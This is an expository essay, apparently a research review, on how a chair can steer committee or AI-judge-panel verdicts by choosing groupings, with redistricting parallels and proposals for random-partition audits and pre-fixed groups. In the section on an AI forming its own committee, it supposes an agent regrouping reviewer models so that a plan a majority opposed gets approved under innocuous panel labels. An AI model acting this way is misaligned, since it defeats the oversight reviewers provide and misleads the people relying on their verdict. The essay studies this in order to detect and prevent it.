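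Part of the missing experiment would need no new model runs, because a panel like the one in Kohli has already produced nine votes on each of 1,000 items. Researchers could apply a group-vote rule, with a fixed rule for ties, to each of the 21,147 ways to partition nine judges, and report how often the verdict changes and how accuracy varies. That panel has two families with two judges each and five with one. There are 378 ways to divide nine judges into groups of those sizes, so researchers could compare the grouping by family with the 377 others. If grouping by family were no more accurate than most of the others, shared ancestry would be a weak reason to choose it.

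Researchers could use the same votes to measure how far a chair could push the result. For each pair of competing systems, they could look for the partition that most helps one of them on half the items, then check whether it still helps on the other half. If committee members talk to each other, the committee would need fresh runs for each partition, because regrouping could change the votes. Such studies would also have to compare multi-agent designs with one another. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* found that researchers rarely do this; most compare their own design only with a single model.

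## What the chair must know, and how its choice can be detected

The nine judges in Kohli had already voted, so anyone with that data could try every grouping and keep the one they preferred. Most chairs would know less. A chair can exploit a partition only if it can choose the groups, the second-stage rule responds to them, and it knows enough about the votes to choose well. A size-weighted average doesn't respond to the grouping, so knowing the votes doesn't help. Under a rule that does respond, what a chair can achieve depends largely on what it knows.

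### How much the chair has to know

The standard model of control assumes the chair knows every ballot, which is more than the chair needs. Among the nine raters, the chair only has to identify B's four supporters and put two in each of two groups. The other five can vote however they like. With 25 raters in five groups of five, nine known supporters are enough. Reger's *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* applies the same standard to chairs who add or remove voters, requiring a plan to succeed however the unknown votes turn out. Reger doesn't cover partition, but finding such a plan for adding voters under plurality stays computationally easy under all nine kinds of partial information in the paper.

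When B has no votes to spare, a single mistake about who supports it can greatly reduce its chance of winning. Suppose the chair picks out four of the nine raters as B's supporters but gets one wrong. One group is then a vote short, and B wins only if the supporter the chair missed is in that group, which has a 20% chance of happening. A random grouping would give B a slightly better chance, 21%. In the panel of 25, the same mistake cuts B's chance from 100% to 12.5%.

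A rater's past votes predict their future votes better than demographic labels do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. Adding gender, age, race and education barely improved accuracy, while training on a person's own earlier ratings improved it by a relatively large margin. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few of a person's ratings of highly controversial items were enough to outperform a general model. A company that employs the same raters for months will have such records.

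Researchers also build "digital twins", language models that each imitate one person based on that person's answers to many questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% of people's own consistency when they answer the same questions again.

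A chair who could forecast votes between A and B that well could already do a lot to steer the result. Kolotilin and Wolitzky show that when only individual votes are uncertain, the chair should plan around each group's expected vote share. Suppose the groups are large, 40% of raters favor B, and the chair labels each rater A or B by forecast. If 72% of the raters with each label vote as forecast, about 27% of all raters must be labeled B. A group with equal numbers of each label splits evenly on average, so the chair can bring B to about half the vote in about 55% of the groups. Perfect knowledge would raise that to 80%, while with random assignment B would reach half the vote in almost none of the groups.

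If each rater votes as labeled with probability *q*, regardless of the label, B can win most of the groups once its share of the raters exceeds 3/4 − *q*/2. This threshold follows because raters labeled as B supporters must make up at least a quarter of the total. It is the usual one quarter when forecasts are perfect, 39% when they are right 72% of the time, and one half when they are no better than coin tosses.

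A forecaster's overall accuracy can be misleading. Predicting A for everyone in the panel of 25 would be right 64% of the time, but it wouldn't help the chair tell the raters apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models come close to predicting the same answer for everyone. Their average error is low because they stay near the population's typical answer.

If the judges are models, the chair may not need to forecast their votes, because it can run them on the item and see how they vote before grouping them. If it does have to forecast, the shared errors that Kohli measured are a risk, because one unexpected shift could change several judges' votes at once and alter the result in more than one group.

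A chair who knows only the population can't tell one rater from another, so every partition with the same group sizes gives B the same chance of winning. The chair can still change that chance by choosing the sizes. If four of nine raters favor B and both the number of groups and their sizes are odd, B's chance ranges from zero, when all nine are in one group or each is in a separate group, to 21% with three groups of three.

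### A setter who never sees the votes

De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026), in *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, describe an agenda setter who has almost complete control without seeing any ballots. The setter divides the candidates, rather than the voters, into two sets. Every voter chooses a favorite from each set, and the two winners meet in a final.

The candidates stand in a circle, and each voter starts at a random candidate and ranks the rest clockwise. To help a favored candidate, the setter assigns the candidates just before it to the other set, so that voters who start at any of them choose the favored candidate in its own set. The setter uses the same method to give the other set a winner that the favored candidate can beat, and alternates the remaining candidates between the sets so that none of them collects many votes. With many candidates,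 the best plan gives the favored candidate about 20% of the votes in its own set, which is enough to win there, and about 80% in the final.

With 51 voters and 30 candidates, the setter has a better than 91% chance of being able to make any of the 30 win by splitting the same voters differently for each. But the setter also designs the distribution that the voters' rankings come from. De Santis and colleagues present its circular preferences as an extreme case, not a realistic electorate.

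The result doesn't carry over to a chair who partitions voters, because the setter knows each candidate's place in the circle, while voters drawn independently from one population are interchangeable until something reveals their preferences. The setter is more like an operator who divides candidate answers into two heats before the judges see them.

### Three routes to a steered result

Electoral districts are the clearest examples of deliberate choice. Kolotilin and Wolitzky describe how Republicans redrew several states' maps before the 2012 US House elections and then won a 33-seat majority with 49.4% of the two-party vote. Wang (2026), in *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, quotes the California mapmaker Paul Mitchell on how software can show a mapmaker that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than more effort could produce.

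A chair can also try several groupings and keep the one whose result looks best. In the panel of 25 with nine supporters of B, B wins in about 0.5% of random groupings. The chance that B wins in at least one is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. A designer who tests several reasonable groupings and reports the most pleasing one might do this without meaning to rig anything.

Checking that each option follows the rules doesn't prevent this. *Agentmandering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a party can cherry-pick a favorable map from many that all comply with the law. In a Utah case, the legislature's expert drew at least ten maps and two committee chairs chose five to publish, according to Utah's Third Judicial District Court's *Ruling and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs said the map that the court adopted instead was also selected, from a set of 10,000 computer-generated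 maps, according to Kiowa County Press' *Redistricting ruling*.

On the third route, an automated optimizer tunes the grouping. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily software can search partitions for a target. Its *short bursts* method makes five random changes to a map, keeps the most biased version it found, and starts again from there. The bias can be measured by the efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party wastes. On North Carolina data, the method took about 11,000 steps to reach a gap of 0.25. The scholars who introduced the measure suggested treating anything above 0.08 as a gerrymander.

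Clark and colleagues explicitly optimized for bias, but an optimizer could also produce it from a target that doesn't involve the candidates' identities. Suppose an operator tunes the grouping of nine judges to make a chatbot's chosen answers shorter, and B is the shorter response. The optimizer would favor one of the 60 groupings in which B wins. Over many items, it would tend to produce unplanned packing and cracking by giving judges who like short answers narrow majorities in most groups.

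A targeted search found no documented case of partition control in an AI pipeline, whether by deliberate choice, selective reporting or an optimizer. One search is only limited evidence that it doesn't happen. Few operators publish both the individual votes and the groups, so an outsider would usually have no way to notice it.

The three routes can produce the same partition, so a rule that forbids only deliberate steering would not apply to the optimizer. Utah's law covers both purpose and effect by banning maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party.

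### When an AI system forms its own committee

Suppose an AI agent must ask nine reviewer models whether its plan can go ahead. Five object and four approve. If the agent can arrange the reviewers into three panels of three, it can get approval by two panels to one. No reviewer would have misreported anything. The agent could describe the panels as covering security, cost and usability.

Unlike an election official, the agent can easily consult the reviewers in private before forming the panels, and it can form new panels for every decision, which leaves no fixed partition to inspect. It also has a stake in the verdict. If its training rewards approved plans, training could reinforce whatever ways of grouping reviewers lead to approval, even if the agent does not explicitly aim to rig the vote. This is an inference from how such a system would work, and no experiment appears to have tested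 it.

In the closest experiment, by Li and colleagues, language models drew electoral districts in a simulation. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro represented the Republicans and the Democrats and were told to advance their party's interests. In each round, one agent chose a map from a computer-generated set, and the other permanently fixed one of that map's districts. They then swapped roles and repeated this on the remaining territory. This procedure, called *choose-and-freeze*, comes from earlier work on fair division.

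The resulting maps varied far less than those from standard sampling methods, and in most of seven swing states they did best or nearly best on two measures of fairness. The first measure, the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district, depends on the map. The second, the average Democratic vote share across districts, is of little use for judging the partition because it is the same for every map when districts have equal populations and turnout.

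Choose-and-freeze wouldn't protect a small committee. If A's agent and B's agent both know the nine raters' votes and the groups have three members each, whoever acts second wins. That agent can freeze one group and divide the other six raters so that its side wins two of the three groups. A simpler safeguard is to have a separate process form the committee, and to record every vote it collects, including any from trial runs.

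### Comparing a partition with random ones

Redistricting experts test suspicious maps with the *ensemble method*. Gold (2026), in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, describes it as drawing a large sample of reasonable plans and checking whether the proposed plan is an outlier. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) counts at least 11 court cases that had used such evidence since the 2020 census. In Utah, a court found the legislature's map more Republican than over 99% of comparable maps drawn without political data.

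An auditor can apply the same idea to a committee by keeping the votes fixed, drawing random partitions under the constraints the chair faced, and counting how often they produce the reported result. With two options and equal groups, simple counting gives the exact frequency.

The three groups of three have nine seats in total, and B's four supporters can occupy C(9, 4) = 126 different sets of seats, all equally likely. B wins only if two groups have two supporters each. There are three ways to choose the group with none, and three ways to choose two seats in each of the others, so B wins in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cases, or 21%. This is the same proportion as 60 of the 280 partitions.

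With 25 seats, B's nine supporters can occupy C(25, 9) = 2,042,975 sets of seats. To win, B needs three supporters in each of three groups. There are ten ways to choose the three groups and ten ways to choose three of the five seats in each, so B wins in 10 × 10³ = 10,000 of these sets.

| Panel | B's supporters | Possible seatings | Seatings in which B wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of three | 4 of 9 | 126 | 27 | 21% |
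| Five groups of five | 9 of 25 | 2,042,975 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

One B victory therefore shows little with nine raters, but with 25 it needs explaining. Repeated results can be informative even with small panels. If a chair regrouped nine raters at random for each of five decisions, a side with four votes each time would win all five about once in 2,200 attempts.

A result of 0.5% means that about five in 1,000 such panels would elect B if their groups were drawn at random, not that there is a 99.5% chance of rigging. An auditor who checks many panels should therefore expect some false alarms.

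Sampling is harder for electoral maps because districts must be connected. The leading method, ReCom, repeatedly merges two neighboring districts and tries to split them again. Gold constructs starting maps that ReCom would take exponentially long to leave. For raters whom the chair can assign freely, the auditor only has to shuffle the list and cut it into groups.

### What the test can miss

The auditor needs the individual votes, which many pipelines discard or hide. The votes must also stay the same when the groups change, but they might not if raters discuss their answers in groups or if each group's data trains a model. Outsiders can't even reproduce the groups that Polis reports.

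The parties must also agree on which partitions to compare, because whoever decides which raters must stay together has much of the chair's power. Suppose the 25 raters work in teams that can't be split. B's nine supporters form three teams of three, and A's sixteen form three teams of two and two teams of five. The only way to make groups of five is to combine each team of three with a team of two and keep each team of five as its own group. B then wins under 100% of the permitted partitions, compared with 0.5% of all partitions into groups of five.

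Expert witnesses have argued over this in court. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who summarized the difficulty as "relative to what?" *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) found that before 2022, the simulated maps in expert testimony largely ignored limits on splitting counties and towns, so none of them resembled a legal plan. In Utah, one of the legislature's experts programmed his software to avoid splitting counties but did not define Salt Lake County as a county.

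The choice of measure can matter as much as the comparison set. Clark and colleagues generated deliberately biased maps and checked how often a version of the test detected them. This version takes many random walks from the suspect map through similar maps and checks whether the suspect map is more biased than almost all of them.

| Measure used to bias and test the maps | Biased maps detected |
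|---|---|
| Partisan Gini, the average asymmetry between parties over all vote shares | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias, the asymmetry at one vote share | 0.5% |

Clark and colleagues suggest that the last two did badly because they can take only a few values. Many similar maps then tie with the suspect one, so it doesn't stand out. A committee's verdict has only two possible values, so finer measures are worth adding. In the panel of 25, for example, B's support is 60% in the median group but averages 36% across the groups.

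A typical result can still be unfair. *Gerrymandering metrics* (2018) describes a state where every plan in the sample has a 60–40 split in every district, so a plan that leaves the smaller party without a seat counts as completely normal. Conversely, an unusual partition may be justified, for example because it groups reviewers with the same expertise. The test can show that a result depends heavily on the grouping, but the auditor still has to judge the reasons for the grouping.

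### Fixing the groups before the votes

A designer can avoid much of this argument by fixing the groups before anyone votes. The chair then can't try several groupings on the actual votes and keep the one with the best result, and an auditor can confirm the timing from a dated record without seeing any individual votes. A chair who can forecast the votes can still choose groups to suit the forecast. Assigning groups at random with a seed fixed in advance, or by a hash, prevents that too, though the partition still affects the result.

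The Utah case shows why it matters what data the chair could see. The legislature's expert drew its map with precinct-level voting data on the screen. He said the data would have been worthless even if he had looked at it, but the court gave this little weight. It accepted testimony from the plaintiffs' expert that he had adjusted the plaintiffs' maps without political data, and noted that his software contained none. Hiding the data offers less protection when the chair already knows the voters, as an operator would after working with the same judges for months.

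Some systems, such as Polis, derive the groups from the votes, so their designers can't fix the groups in advance. They can still fix the clustering method, its settings and when it runs. If a committee makes many decisions, they also need to fix the rule for changing its groups, since early votes help a chair forecast later ones. Even when groups are chosen by hand and fixed before the vote, an auditor would still want the individual votes, because a chair with good forecasts could have committed to a winning partition.
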